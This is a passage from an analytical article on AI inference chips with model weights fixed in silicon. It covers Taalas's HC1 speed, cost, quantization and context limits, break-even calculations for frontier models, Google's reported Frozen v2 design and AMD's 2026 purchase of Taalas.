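400 users ÷ (121 GB ÷ 4,800 GB per second) = about 15,900 tokens a second

That nearly matches the HC1's output, though each of the 400 users gets only 40 tokens a second. Storing the weights and the cache in 8 bits would double the total. Real systems fall well short of these upper limits, but the calculation shows that an HC1 might replace one or two H200s in a busy data centre, not 74.

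Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured the same tradeoff on the B300. With one user, it generated 445 tokens a second and used 994 millijoules per token. With 16 users, it generated a total of 2,346 tokens a second and used 347 millijoules per token, but each user waited three times as long for the next token.

Batching also shrinks the HC1's energy advantage. The H200 uses up to 700 watts. At 230 tokens a second, that is about 3 joules per token, more than 200 times as much as the HC1 uses. At the theoretical batch speed of 15,900 tokens a second, the H200 would use 44 millijoules per token, compared with 12 to 15 for the HC1. That three- to fourfold advantage is still worth having, and it would be larger against real GPUs, which don't reach the theoretical speed.

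The HC1 might also produce more than 17,000 tokens a second in total if it can process several users' texts at once, each in a different layer, as Liu and colleagues' design does. Taalas advertises only the speed per user, and each additional user would need a separate KV cache in the chip's limited SRAM.

### The cost of a million tokens

Taalas's cost advantage depends on the same choice of comparison. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* reports a cost of 0.75 cents per million tokens for the HC1, against 20 to 49 cents on GPUs. AI Central puts the cost at roughly 2 cents for NVIDIA's Blackwell processors running comparable open models, and says Groq charges 6 cents for Llama 3.1 8B. The GPU figures probably differ because an operator who wants fast answers can't batch many users' requests on one GPU. If so, the HC1 would be up to 65 times cheaper than GPUs for a customer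 who needs speed, but less than three times cheaper for one who doesn't mind waiting.

Groq's figure is also a price, which includes profit and unused capacity, whereas Taalas's is an estimate of its own cost. At 17,000 tokens a second and 0.75 cents per million, a card running constantly would generate about $4,000 worth of tokens in a year. Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would take about $200 of that, and the rest would have to pay for the card, its share of the server and the development of the chip. heise online found no announced price for the HC1, so outsiders can't check whether $4,000 a year is enough. The calculation also assumes steady demand. If demand for Llama 3.1 8B falls, an operator can switch a GPU to another model but can't do the same with an HC1.

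### What outsiders could check

Taalas describes the HC1 as a technology demonstrator. The company put a public chatbot online and let developers apply for access to a service behind it. heise online reached almost 16,000 tokens a second with the chatbot. CNX Software got between 15,000 and 16,000 on ordinary questions and nearly 20,000 when it asked for the sum of 2 and 2. When CNX Software asked for a 100-page book on the meaning of life, the chatbot returned a 14-chapter outline of about 1,000 tokens in 0.064 seconds, at 15,651 tokens a second. The H200 would need more than four seconds to generate a text of that length.

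CNX Software took these speeds from the chatbot's own display, so they are not independent measurements. But anyone can tell an instant answer from one that takes four seconds, so it is hard to doubt that the HC1 is far faster than a GPU for one person. Its exact speed is less certain, as is its speed with long prompts, with an adapter, or with many people using the same chip. In March 2026, AI Central noted that nobody had yet published independent tests. Artificial Analysis had measured three of the rivals in Taalas's chart, but the HC1 figure came from Taalas.

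### Three-bit weights

The HC1 is weakest on quality. It combines 3-bit and 6-bit weights in a format Taalas invented because, Bajic says, low-precision formats were not yet standardised when the company began its design. Three bits can represent only eight different values, so many weights that differed in Meta's original become identical. Bajic acknowledges "some quality degradations" compared with the same model on GPUs.

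A contractor who worked on the model's quantization was blunter in The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, calling it very aggressive for Llama 3.1 and writing that it "clearly impacts model quality". He expects better quantization to be the easy part of the next version, since the hard part was getting the whole process from model to chip to work. Taalas paid him, which gave him a reason to be optimistic about future versions but not to exaggerate the current problem.

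Neither he nor Bajic gives test scores. According to heise online, it was unclear how much the loss would matter in practice, especially for tasks more complex than simple conversation.

The owner of an HC1 can't load a better-quantized version of the model. Adapters can recover some of the quality lost to quantization, and the contractor sees a lot of potential in them, but they share the SRAM with the KV cache.

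### How much text fits

That SRAM also limits how long a text the HC1 can handle. Bajic gives no maximum for the context window. The transistor count puts a rough ceiling on it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the KV cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number, or a little over a million bits. With six transistors per bit, each token of text occupies about 6.3 million transistors:

| Length of text | Transistors for a 16-bit KV cache | Share of the chip |
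|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 12.6 billion | 24% |
| 4,000 tokens | 25 billion | 47% |
| 8,000 tokens | 50 billion | 95% |

Each weight needs at least one transistor, so 8,000 tokens could not fit even if the chip had no circuits for arithmetic. Taalas could store the cache in fewer bits, and at 4 bits the same space would hold four times as much text. But Llama 3.1 8B can handle 128,000 tokens on a GPU, and no plausible compression would fit that many on this chip. The 1,000-token prompts and answers in Taalas's chart are therefore close to what the HC1 does best. That length would suit a short conversation or a simple command, but not a long report or the files of a software project.

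### A model from July 2024

By February 2026 Llama 3.1 8B was already old. Bajic concedes that it is not a leading model. He says Taalas chose it because it was small and openly available, so the company could build it into a chip without much negotiation or logistics. heise online points out that a quantized version also runs, although very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer.

An old model can still be useful. AI Central argues that businesses often keep a model for months or years once they have tested it and built products around it. The Next Platform notes that many people complained when OpenAI moved them from an older model to GPT-5. A company that needs to sort short messages or turn spoken commands into actions might be content with the same model for a long time.

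It is harder to say who needs 17,000 tokens a second from Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody can read that fast, so the speed matters mainly when a program is waiting for the answer or when a model writes a lot that no person will read. Bajic has in mind AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and call a model at each one. The Weekly Kaitchup looks forward to reasoning models, which at this speed could write thousands of intermediate tokens in under a second and use the time saved to try several solutions. But Llama 3.1 8B came out just before developers began releasing such models, and a long chain of reasoning would soon fill the HC1's SRAM.

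## From February 2026: whether a frontier model could be built this way and would pay

Llama 3.1 8B suited Taalas because it fits on one chip. Frontier models are far larger, and their developers soon replace them. After the HC1 appeared, debate shifted to whether several such chips could together hold a frontier model, and whether they would earn back their cost before customers moved to a newer model.

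### Fifty chips in a row

Taalas planned to fit about 20 billion weights on each chip of its second generation, the HC2. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, but the openly available Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights:

1,000 billion ÷ 20 billion = 50 chips

Kharya told The Next Platform that even models with trillions of weights would need only a "few tens of chips". That is about right for a model with one trillion weights, but one with two trillion would take 100 chips.

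The first chip would hold the model's first few layers, calculate their output and pass it to the second chip, and so on until the last chip produced a token. The process would then repeat for the next token. Little data would move between chips. In DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, each chip would pass on about 7,000 numbers, or 14 kilobytes. The links in Liu and colleagues' design carry 128 GB a second with a delay of under 100 nanoseconds, so each transfer would take about 0.2 microseconds.

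Taalas has simulated a 30-chip system of this kind for R1. The Weekly Kaitchup gives its speed as about 12,000 tokens a second for each user and its cost as 7.6 cents per million tokens. Wccftech reported the system as an achievement, but The Weekly Kaitchup, whose author worked for Taalas, calls it a simulation. Dividing R1's 671 billion weights among 30 chips puts about 22 billion on each, so the simulation must describe the HC2. The HC1 holds 8 billion weights per chip, so R1 would need 84 of them.

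The simulated speed is plausible. At 12,000 tokens a second, a token takes 83 microseconds to pass through R1's 61 layers, or 1.4 microseconds per layer. Handovers account for about 6 of the 83 microseconds. The HC1 already takes 1.8 microseconds per Llama layer. R1's layers are much bigger, but they need not take longer if each block of read-only memory has its own arithmetic circuits and all the blocks in use work at the same time.

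Fifty chips is also a reasonable amount of silicon. If the HC2 is the same size as the HC1, fifty of them would cover about 41,000 square millimetres, slightly less than one of Cerebras's wafer-sized chips. Storing a trillion 4-bit weights in SRAM would take twelve of those wafers.

A more awkward problem is that all 50 chips are different. Each needs its own pair of custom masks, and the whole line stops if one chip fails. If 2% of chips failed each year, a 50-chip machine would have a 64% chance of at least one failure that year. A company with a thousand machines can easily keep spares of all 50 designs, but someone with a single machine would have to buy a second set or wait for a replacement. The owner of a GPU rack, by contrast, can replace any processor with another of the same type.

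No public test has settled whether the design works at this scale, and neither Taalas nor its buyer, AMD, appears to have shown a working HC2 or a frontier model built into a chip. In February, Bajic expected to deploy a frontier model on the HC2 in the winter. The Next Platform reported that a 20-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 would come first, by summer, although Meta never released Llama 3.1 in that size. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) reported in November that AMD had completed the purchase but had not said which products would use the technology or when.

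### Idle experts

A mixture of experts such as R1 uses only about 5% of its weights for each token, but a machine with its weights fixed in the wiring needs silicon for all of them. It also saves fewer memory reads for the number of weights it holds. Only one weight in 18 saves a read per token in R1, while every weight does in a model like Llama 3.1 8B.

Idle circuits use little power, which partly answers this objection. In Liu and colleagues' design for gpt-oss-120b, also a mixture of experts, the area that holds the weights uses about 0.13 watts per square millimetre, compared with about 0.9 for the rest of the chip. Unused experts therefore make a machine bigger and more expensive but not much hotter.

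A mixture of experts also makes batching less effective on GPUs. Each R1 layer sends a token to 8 of its 256 experts. If 100 users each need a token and the tokens are spread evenly across the experts, about 96% of the experts have at least one user, so the GPUs still have to read nearly all the weights. But each reading of an expert serves only about three users, whereas in a model without experts each reading of a weight would serve all 100. A provider needs 3,200 users in a batch before each reading of an expert serves 100. Very large providers have that many, so the objection still holds for them.

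### Room for long texts

The KV cache is a harder problem, though spreading a model over many chips helps. DeepSeek's compressed cache takes about 9 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens, but each chip stores only the part for its own layers, about 300 MB on a 30-chip machine. Liu and colleagues fit 320 MB of fast memory on each of their chips, using about a sixth of the area. Such a machine could therefore handle one user's text of 128,000 tokens, far more than the HC1 can hold, without any HBM.

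However, a single user would leave the machine mostly idle. That user's token is on one chip at a time while the other 29 wait. Thirty users could keep every chip busy, but they would have to share the cache. With 320 megabytes per chip, the machine could hold the texts of:

- one user with 137,000 tokens,
- four users with 34,000 tokens each, or
- thirty users with about 4,500 tokens each.

Like a GPU, then, a weight-fixed machine is cheap only if it serves many users at once. Users on a GPU share each reading of the weights, whereas a weight-fixed machine needs enough of them to fill its pipeline.

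Designers could add HBM, as Liu and colleagues do, but a weight-fixed machine would lose some of its simplicity and much of its speed. If each chip had a stack that delivered 2 TB a second, reading 300 megabytes would take 0.15 milliseconds, and 30 chips doing so one after another would take 4.5 milliseconds per token. A user with a very long text would get about 220 tokens a second instead of 12,000. The chips could start reading the record of earlier tokens before their turn, because it doesn't depend on the new token, but they would need somewhere to store it.

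A better solution is to build models with smaller caches into the chips. Qwen3-Next uses ordinary attention in only a quarter of its layers, so its cache grows about a quarter as fast as it would if every layer used ordinary attention. If more developers adopt such architectures, long texts will become much less of an obstacle. The chipmaker can't make that change alone, because the developer chooses the architecture before training the model.

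### The shortest life that pays

Whether a weight-fixed machine is worth buying depends on how long people use its model. Suppose that a machine costs K, including its share of the masks, produces R tokens a day, and stays in use for L days. If the energy for each token costs e, then the total cost per token is:

K ÷ (L × R) + e

A programmable rival has the same formula with its own values, K′, R′, L′ and e′. The weight-fixed machine wins if its cost per token is lower. Setting the two costs equal and solving for L gives the shortest life at which it breaks even:

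L = (K/R) ÷ (K′/(L′R′) + e′ − e)

L lasts until customers lose interest in one model. The owner of the rival hardware can load a new model at any time, so L′ lasts until that hardware wears out or becomes too inefficient.

SemiAnalysis has measured the cost of running R1 on the GB300 NVL72, an NVIDIA rack with 72 processors. According to *DeepSeek R1 — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar*, a large company that owns the rack pays 5 cents per million tokens if each user gets 95 tokens a second, and 14 cents if each gets 167. These figures include hardware and running costs, so they can replace the whole of K′/(L′R′) + e′. They may understate the cost of generated tokens, though, because they may count prompt tokens too. That page refers to output tokens, but SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs MI300X Performance per Dollar* gives nearly the same figures for total tokens, which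 would include prompts.

Taalas's simulated cost of 7.6 cents falls between the two. By the company's estimate, its machine would cost more than a GPU rack when serving users who accept slower output, and about half as much when serving users who want 167 tokens a second.

The weight-fixed side needs more guesswork, because Taalas has published neither a price nor the cost of its masks. The example below assumes that:

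- A 30-chip machine costs $100,000 without its share of the masks, or about $3,300 per chip with its card and part of a server.
- It produces 50,000 tokens a second for about four users together, or 4.32 billion tokens a day. At 7.6 cents per million, a single user's 12,000 tokens a second would bring in less than $1,000 per chip in a year, while Taalas's figures for the HC1 imply about $4,000. With four users, the two estimates agree.
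- It uses 7.5 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which adds 0.4 cents per million tokens.
- Building in a new model costs $30 million once. Liu and colleagues' estimate for an update works out at about $230,000 per mask. Two masks for each of 30 chips would then cost $14 million, and the rest pays for engineering and testing.

The $30 million is shared among all the machines with that model, and demand determines how many there are. At a trillion tokens a day, an operator needs 231 machines, so each one's share is about $130,000 and K is $230,000. K/R is then $53 for each million tokens of daily output. Against the 5-cent rival:

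L = $53 ÷ ($0.05 − $0.004) = about 1,160 days

| Demand for the model | Machines | Break-even against 5 cents | Break-even against 14 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 billion tokens a day | 58 | 8.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 trillion | 231 | 3.2 years | 13 months |
| 5 trillion | 1,157 | 21 months | 7 months |

The first row is close to the most that DeepSeek could have needed in early 2025. The Decoder reported that the company would take in $562,027 a day if it charged the full R1 price for every token, including $2.19 per million output tokens. Even if all that money came from output tokens, DeepSeek would have generated only 257 billion of them a day. A successful developer could therefore have too few users to justify the cost of the masks.

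For a given demand, the cost per token depends on how long the model stays in use. At 5 trillion tokens a day, a million tokens would cost about 16 cents if the operator retired the machines after six months, 8 cents after a year and 4 cents after two.

Throughput matters almost as much. If the machine could keep all 30 chips busy, it would produce 360,000 tokens a second, and the two break-even times in the last row would fall to about six months and about nine weeks. Those in the first row would still be 6.8 and 2.4 years, because masks make up most of the cost there.

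The $30 million could also be far too low. In August 2025, Liu and colleagues estimated the one-off cost of their own kind of chip for several models: $38 million for Llama 3 8B, $353 million for DeepSeek-V3 and $462 million for the trillion-weight Kimi K2. They later reduced their estimate for gpt-oss-120b by between a third and two thirds, so these figures are probably too high. The figures also cover a complete new design, whereas Taalas hopes to use the same base chip for many models. But with $353 million instead of $30 million, the last row would become 5.6 years and 23 months.

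A weight-fixed machine also has to compete with next year's GPUs as well as those on sale now. According to The Decoder's figures, DeepSeek's own servers cost $16 an hour for eight H800s and generated 14,800 tokens a second, which comes to about 30 cents per million tokens. Each user got only 20 to 22 tokens a second. Against those servers, the weight-fixed machine in the last row would have broken even in about 100 days. But by 2026 a GPU rack could serve each user more than four times as fast for roughly a sixth of the cost.

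The rival's cost could also rise. If hardware makes up four fifths of the 5 cents and the rack lasts half as long as its owner planned, the cost rises to 9 cents and the 21 months fall to 11. More expensive memory would have a similar effect.

### Time at the top and time in service

Few models remain the most capable for anywhere near that long. Epoch AI puts the median at about seven weeks. Taalas takes two months to build a model into chips, so the model would usually have lost first place before the chips were ready. Even in the most favourable case above, with all 30 chips busy and customers who want fast answers, breaking even takes nine weeks.

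But people keep using a model for some time after a better one appears. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and planned to remove it from ChatGPT, the company's main product, about six months later, in October. A version with its weights built into the chip would have missed at least the first two months, leaving at most about four. That is well short of the seven months required in the example at 5 trillion tokens a day.

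Smaller models can last longer. In February 2026 Cerebras still sold access to the 19-month-old Llama 3.1 8B at 10 cents per million tokens, according to The Weekly Kaitchup. Liu and colleagues assume that a large model typically stays in service for three years, and give GPT-4 as their example.

These cases show that old models remain available, which is weaker evidence than it looks. A provider can keep an unpopular model on a few GPUs for the customers who still need it, and use the rest of its GPUs for something else. Weight-fixed machines have to be busy to pay for themselves. Suppose that demand for a model halves every six months after the machines arrive. The total number of tokens it will ever produce is then:

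daily demand at the start × 6 months ÷ ln 2 = daily demand × 8.7 months

Even if the provider never switched the model off, the machines would do only as much work in total as they could in 8.7 months at full demand. That is enough to reach the seven-month break-even but not the 21-month one. Reaching 21 months would require demand to halve no faster than about every 15 months. No provider seems to have published figures on how quickly demand for its older models falls.

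An operator could reduce the risk by buying fewer machines. If it expects a fifth of today's users to remain in two years, it can buy weight-fixed machines for that fifth and serve everyone else with GPUs. The machines would then stay busy much longer. But the masks cost the same for 200 machines as for 1,000, so this works only for a model with enormous demand at the start.

The economics look much better for a model that fits on one chip. With the same assumptions per chip, an HC1 would cost $3,300 and a new model $1 million. AI Central estimated that GPUs run comparable models for about 2 cents per million tokens. At 250 billion tokens a day, the HC1 would break even after ten or eleven months, while R1 would need years at the same demand. Llama 3.1 8B has been on sale for about twice that long. Chips with fixed weights could therefore make economic sense for small, stable models years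 before they do for frontier models, if enough people want the same small model.

Models may also start to last longer. The Next Platform wrote in February that the time between major releases was growing, though Epoch AI's seven weeks suggests the lead still changes hands quickly. Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won’t remove the biggest bottleneck* argues that new legislation and the AI industry's growing interest in slowing down would give companies more reason to keep the models they have. It adds that businesses have not yet exhausted what older models can do. That is probably true, but customers may still prefer a new model, especially if it costs about the same as the old one.

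### What speed is worth when an agent has to wait

The comparison so far has ignored speed, but R1 at 12,000 tokens a second is a different product from R1 at 95. GPUs can't come close to 12,000, and even a moderate increase in their speed is expensive. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the output of each GPU from 5,900 to 200 tokens a second, so each token cost about 30 times as much.

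Techzine doubts that users would notice all the extra speed. AI agents spend part of their time waiting for tools, such as web pages, databases and other programs, and a faster model doesn't make those tools respond sooner. In Techzine's example, a half-second wait hardly matters today but would take up a much larger share of the total time if the model wrote thousands of tokens a second.

Suppose that an agent carries out 100 steps. At each one it writes 500 tokens and then waits half a second for a tool:

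| Speed | Writing, per step | Writing and waiting, per step | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens a second | 5 s | 5.5 s | 9 minutes 10 seconds |
| 750 | 0.67 s | 1.17 s | 1 minute 57 seconds |
| 12,000 | 0.04 s | 0.54 s | 54 seconds |

Techzine reported that OpenAI had promised the speed in the middle row for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras's chips, and that selected customers already had access. Increasing the speed from 100 to 750 tokens a second saves more than seven minutes. Increasing it to 12,000 makes the model another 16 times as fast but saves only about one more minute. If each tool call took five seconds, the task would take about 17, 9 and 8 minutes at the three speeds.

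Techzine also points out that a very fast chip would work in short bursts with long gaps. In the last row, the agent uses the model only 8% of the time. The chip could work for other agents the rest of the time, but it doesn't have room for all their KV caches. It could move each waiting agent's cache to ordinary memory and fetch it back when the tool responds. For a text of 32,000 tokens, a 30-chip machine would move about 75 megabytes per chip, which would take 0.6 milliseconds over links like those in Liu and colleagues' design. The gaps are therefore mainly a problem for the user, who still has to wait for the tools.

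Speed is worth much more when a model works without tools. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before it answers takes more than three minutes at 100 tokens a second, 27 seconds at 750, and less than two seconds at 12,000. Techzine expects that developers with very fast models would have them do more of the work themselves and call fewer tools. Developers might also speed up the tools, many of which were built for people who don't notice a delay of half a second.

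Programmable hardware will compete for these customers too. NVIDIA has used Groq's technology to design a rack, the Groq 3 LPX, for speeds approaching 1,000 tokens a second per user. The Next Platform reports that NVIDIA paid $20 billion for Groq, and NVIDIA evidently expects customers to pay extra for speed. But if they can get 1,000 tokens a second from a machine that also runs next year's models, a weight-fixed machine has to attract customers who need even more speed.

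A high enough price would make up for low demand. If customers paid 50 cents per million tokens for R1 at 12,000 tokens a second, the weight-fixed machines would earn back their cost in about nine and a half months at 250 billion tokens a day. At that volume, it would take 2.9 years if they had to match a rival's price of 14 cents. Taalas has shown that a free chatbot running at similar speed impresses people, but nobody has yet shown how many would pay for it.

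## July to December 2026: what Google, AMD and the AI laboratories chose

Companies that run frontier models or sell processors for them rarely publish what they know about their costs and how long customers keep using a model, but several of their decisions became public in the second half of 2026. Google had reportedly considered building Gemini's weights into a chip and decided against it. AMD bought the company that had built a much smaller model into a chip, while the leading AI laboratories kept committing far larger sums to programmable chips.

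### Google's two Frozen designs

On 20 July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google was working on a server chip, informally called Frozen v2, that would contain part of the design of Gemini, its family of AI models. The reporters relied on two people with direct knowledge of the project, and Google has not confirmed the report. A spokesperson replied that not every project goes into production and that "this rigorous exploration is central to our full stack approach". Other outlets based their stories on The Information's report, so they are not independent evidence.

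The "v2" distinguishes the chip from an earlier design. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture*, Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on the first TPU, led a proposal to build Gemini's weights into the chip. Google set it aside because a chip with a single version of Gemini would have gone out of date too quickly. Frozen v2 would fix parts of the architecture in the chip and load the weights from a file, so Google could use it for successive Gemini releases that shared that architecture. Press accounts of Gemini "baked" into the hardware, such as Republic World's *Google May be Building a New AI Chip*, therefore fit the abandoned design better than the current one.

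If the report is right, it is strong evidence against weight-fixed chips for frontier models, because few companies are better placed than Google to use them. Google trains the model, designs its own chips and runs them in its own data centres. It wouldn't have to negotiate with another company for the weights, and it has enough users to spread the cost of the photomasks over many chips. The reported objection was the short life of each model version, which also made the break-even calculations for DeepSeek R1 so difficult.

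Google also has a cheaper alternative to weight-fixed chips than most companies do, because it designs its own TPUs and doesn't pay NVIDIA's profit margin on them. In the earlier example with five trillion tokens a day, a weight-fixed machine took 21 months to break even against a GPU rack that produced a million tokens for 5 cents. Against a TPU that produced them for 3 cents, the same machine would need about three years. Google doesn't publish its real cost, but any saving on TPUs makes it harder for a weight-fixed chip to pay for itself.

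An architecture-fixed chip is less risky for Google than it was for Etched, which had to guess what other companies' models would look like. Google can design its next models to fit the chip. But a chip takes two or three years to develop, and Google reportedly wants to deploy this one as early as 2028, so its engineers would have to decide by about 2027 what Gemini will look like for several years afterwards. If its researchers found a better kind of attention in 2029, they would have to give it up, adapt it to the chip or run it on TPUs. Google's hardware would then influence which research ideas it used, as in Hooker's hardware lottery.

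Google can limit that risk by building into the chip only the parts of the model that have changed little since 2019, such as matrix multiplication. Tom's Hardware reports that Google hasn't yet decided how much of the model to build in.

Google also plans to make far fewer Frozen chips than TPUs, of which it has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million in 2028. It regards this generation of Frozen chips partly as a trial run for more specialised ones. Google is unlikely to offer the chip to outside customers because it would suit only Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon*. Google does offer TPUs to other companies, including Meta, and has an internal goal of capturing a tenth of NVIDIA's annual revenue, which gives it a commercial reason to keep TPUs programmable.

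### Where a sixfold gain could come from

Google employees working on Frozen v2 projected that it would produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power as the newest TPUs. If Google moved a tenth of the electricity it uses for running Gemini to chips that efficient, Gemini's total token output would rise by 50 to 90%.

The projection is bold, because TPUs already leave out most of what makes a general-purpose processor inefficient. Tom's Hardware explains that a TPU determines at runtime how to handle the loaded model. Fixing some of those choices in the circuit would reduce the steps and data movement needed for each query. One of the two sources said answers could also arrive quickly enough to make new applications possible.

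Using fewer instructions would probably not save much on its own, since control circuits took up only 2% of the first TPU chip. Moving less data could save more. A language model performs the same operations in the same order for every token, so a designer could arrange the circuits in that order and have each one pass its result directly to the next. A programmable chip often has to write each result to memory and read it back.

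But Frozen v2 would still have to load its weights. If reading the weights and the KV cache from HBM accounts for a fifth of the energy a TPU uses per token, and Frozen v2 reads just as much, Frozen v2 could be at most five times as efficient, even if everything else on the chip used no energy. For a tenfold gain, those reads could account for no more than a tenth of the TPU's energy. Google's engineers may also plan to reduce the reads, for example by storing weights in fewer bits or keeping more of them in SRAM, but neither method requires a fixed architecture.

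It is also unclear whether the engineers compared the chip with the TPUs of 2026 or with those they expect in 2028. If TPUs become twice as efficient by 2028, an advantage of 6 to 10 times over the 2026 chips would shrink to 3 to 5 times. The projection is best read as a design target, because nobody has built the chip yet and the people who made the projection want the project to succeed.

### AMD buys Taalas

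AMD announced its agreement to buy Taalas on 6 August, less than three weeks after the report about Google, and completed the purchase on 17 November. AMD's announcements gave no price, but 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, found one in the quarterly report that AMD filed in November. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, but up to $1.4 billion of that depends on certain conditions, so AMD is certain to pay only about $1.5 billion. Tech.eu's *AMD acquires AI chip startup Taalas for $2.9B* (2026) leaves out the conditions, which makes the deal look almost twice as large as it may turn out to be. Neither account explains what the conditions are. Such conditions often require the new owner's products to reach certain goals or key employees to stay.

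This is a modest bet for AMD. Its third-quarter revenue was $13.4 billion, according to Observer's *Lisa Su Is Giving AMD's Biggest A.I. Customers a Stake* (2026), so $1.5 billion is about ten days' revenue. AMD could justify that price even if it thought weight-fixed chips had only a small chance of becoming important.

The price was very good for Taalas's investors, who had put in about $220 million. One of them, Tihomir Bajić of the Belgrade firm Fifth Quarter Ventures, told Tech.eu that the sale proved his fund right to bet on AI chips. The investment did pay off, but his fund profits from the sale whether or not AMD ever sells a chip with a model built in, so his comment is not evidence that such chips will find customers.

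AMD has been vague about its plans. AMD (2026) announced in August that it would integrate Taalas's technology into its plans for future accelerators and develop complete systems that combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs. The announcement describes a technology that "optimizes inference dataflows" and reduces bottlenecks in computing and memory, which could equally describe a programmable processor. It never mentions weights fixed in a chip, and comes closest in a remark by Ljubisa Bajic about "building the hardware around the model".

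AMD might sell successors to the HC1, or use Taalas's compact memory for the parts of a model that rarely change. It might also have wanted mainly the people and their tools. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) argues that AMD was buying the two-month process for turning a model into a chip, along with an experienced founding team. SiliconANGLE notes that Taalas was AMD's third AI acquisition in nine months, after MK1, which speeds up inference, and Mext, which makes better use of memory. These acquisitions suggest that AMD was collecting many ways to improve inference without committing to any of them.

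Weight-fixed chips could be useful alongside GPUs. For example, the GPUs could process a long prompt and pass the KV cache to a weight-fixed chip, which would generate the answer. Both would have to run the same model, and when customers moved to a newer one, only the GPUs could switch to it.

A weight-fixed chip could also run the small model that guesses ahead in speculative decoding. At the HC1's speed, guessing four tokens would take about a quarter of a millisecond, while a GPU rack that gives each user 95 tokens a second needs about 10 milliseconds for each step of the large model. If the small model became outdated, the large model would reject more of its guesses, which would slow the system down but wouldn't make the answers worse. The two models would need to divide text into tokens in the same way. The improvement might also be slight, because GPUs already run small guessing models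 fairly quickly. AMD has not publicly proposed either arrangement.

AMD also gave no timetable for the first products when it completed the purchase, and no forecast of revenue from them, according to *AMD-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German site for investors.

Meanwhile, AMD's customers are buying its programmable chips. Observer reports that by early November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were running models on the first Helios systems, which have 72 GPUs per rack. AMD's quarterly data-centre revenue had nearly doubled in a year to $8.5 billion, and its chief executive, Lisa Su, acknowledged that demand exceeded supply. AMD has little reason to offer those customers a product that competes directly with its GPUs, which may be why it describes Taalas's technology as something to use alongside them.

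### Specialising by task instead of by model

Other chipmakers also specialised their products for inference, but mostly by designing them for one stage of it rather than for a particular model.

The most expensive example is NVIDIA's December 2025 agreement to license Groq's inference technology, which SiliconANGLE and Tom's Hardware put at $20 billion. The Next Platform described that sum as the price of Groq itself, but the other two outlets call the agreement a licence. NVIDIA presented a chip based on the technology, the Groq 3, at its GTC conference in March 2026. Groq's approach relies on SRAM, so an operator can still load a new model.

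NVIDIA reportedly agreed to pay about seven times the maximum price of Taalas for Groq's technology, which generates tokens quickly on a programmable chip. The difference doesn't precisely measure the value of flexibility, because Groq was an older company that already served customers, while Taalas had one demonstration chip. But NVIDIA knows its customers' needs as well as anyone, and it chose the technology that can change models, even though it uses more silicon.

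Google made a similar choice for its main products. In April 2026 it announced its eighth generation of TPUs, the first with separate versions for training and inference. An inference chip can leave out some of what training requires, such as the capacity to store intermediate results for backpropagation, and still run any model that suits a TPU. Amazon divided the work further in December with Trainium3SR, which uses different chips for prefill and decode.

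This kind of specialisation carries much less risk than building a particular model into a chip. Developers have replaced many models and several kinds of attention since 2019, but every leading language model still goes through training, prefill and decode. A model that didn't generate tokens one after another would make a decode chip less useful, but that would be a much bigger change than a new version of Gemini.

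### The laboratories' own chips

Several AI developers are also designing their own chips. IBM's *The great AI chip rush* lists OpenAI's first inference chip, Jalapeño, developed with the chip company Broadcom, as well as Microsoft's Maia family and Meta's accelerators. Anthropic is reportedly exploring a chip project.

These companies control both the model and the chip, so they could in principle do what Google considered, but nothing in IBM's account suggests that any of them has. Microsoft intends Maia to support AI services across its cloud, which requires a chip that can run more than one model. The account gives no technical details of Jalapeño, so the chip could be anything from fully programmable to closely fitted to one architecture. Fixed weights would be a strange choice for OpenAI, because it planned to remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT about six months after releasing it.

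IBM's experts give two reasons for the laboratories' interest in chips, and neither requires building a model into the chip. The first is that processors are scarce, and a company with its own design depends less on suppliers that also serve its competitors. The second is that a chip designed for a company's own models can be more efficient. Mihai Criveti, an IBM engineer, says, "It runs just this one specific model, but it runs it really, really well". He was speaking about custom chips in general, so he probably meant a chip optimised for one model rather than one that can run only that model, like the HC1.

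The table places these projects on the scale from programmable to weight-fixed.

| Company | Chip | What is fixed | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Eighth-generation TPUs | No model; separate versions for training and inference | Announced in April |
| Google | Frozen v2 | Parts of Gemini's architecture | Unconfirmed; possible deployment from 2028 |
| Google | First Frozen design | Gemini's weights | Reportedly set aside |
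| AMD | Instinct GPUs in Helios racks | No model | Shipping since September |
| AMD | Taalas's technology | All the weights in the HC1; AMD's plans unknown | Bought in November; no product announced |
| NVIDIA | Groq 3 | No model; specialised for fast inference | Presented in March |
| Amazon | Trainium3SR | No model; separate chips for prefill and decode | Introduced in December |
| OpenAI and Broadcom | Jalapeño | Designed for inference; further details unclear | Unveiled |
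| Microsoft and Meta | Maia and Meta's accelerators | No model, as far as is known | In development or use |
| Anthropic | None announced | Unknown | Reportedly exploring |

Pai's August survey lists no other manufactured chip with a model's weights in its masks. A company could be developing one in secret, as Google apparently did with the first Frozen design.

### Sixty billion dollars for GPUs

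The laboratories' largest commitments are to chips that can run different models. Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge* reports that AMD agreed in February to sell Meta up to $60 billion of AI chips over five years. OpenAI has committed $20 billion to Cerebras, whose chips hold model weights in SRAM. Amazon has a $60 billion deal for AI chips from Qualcomm.

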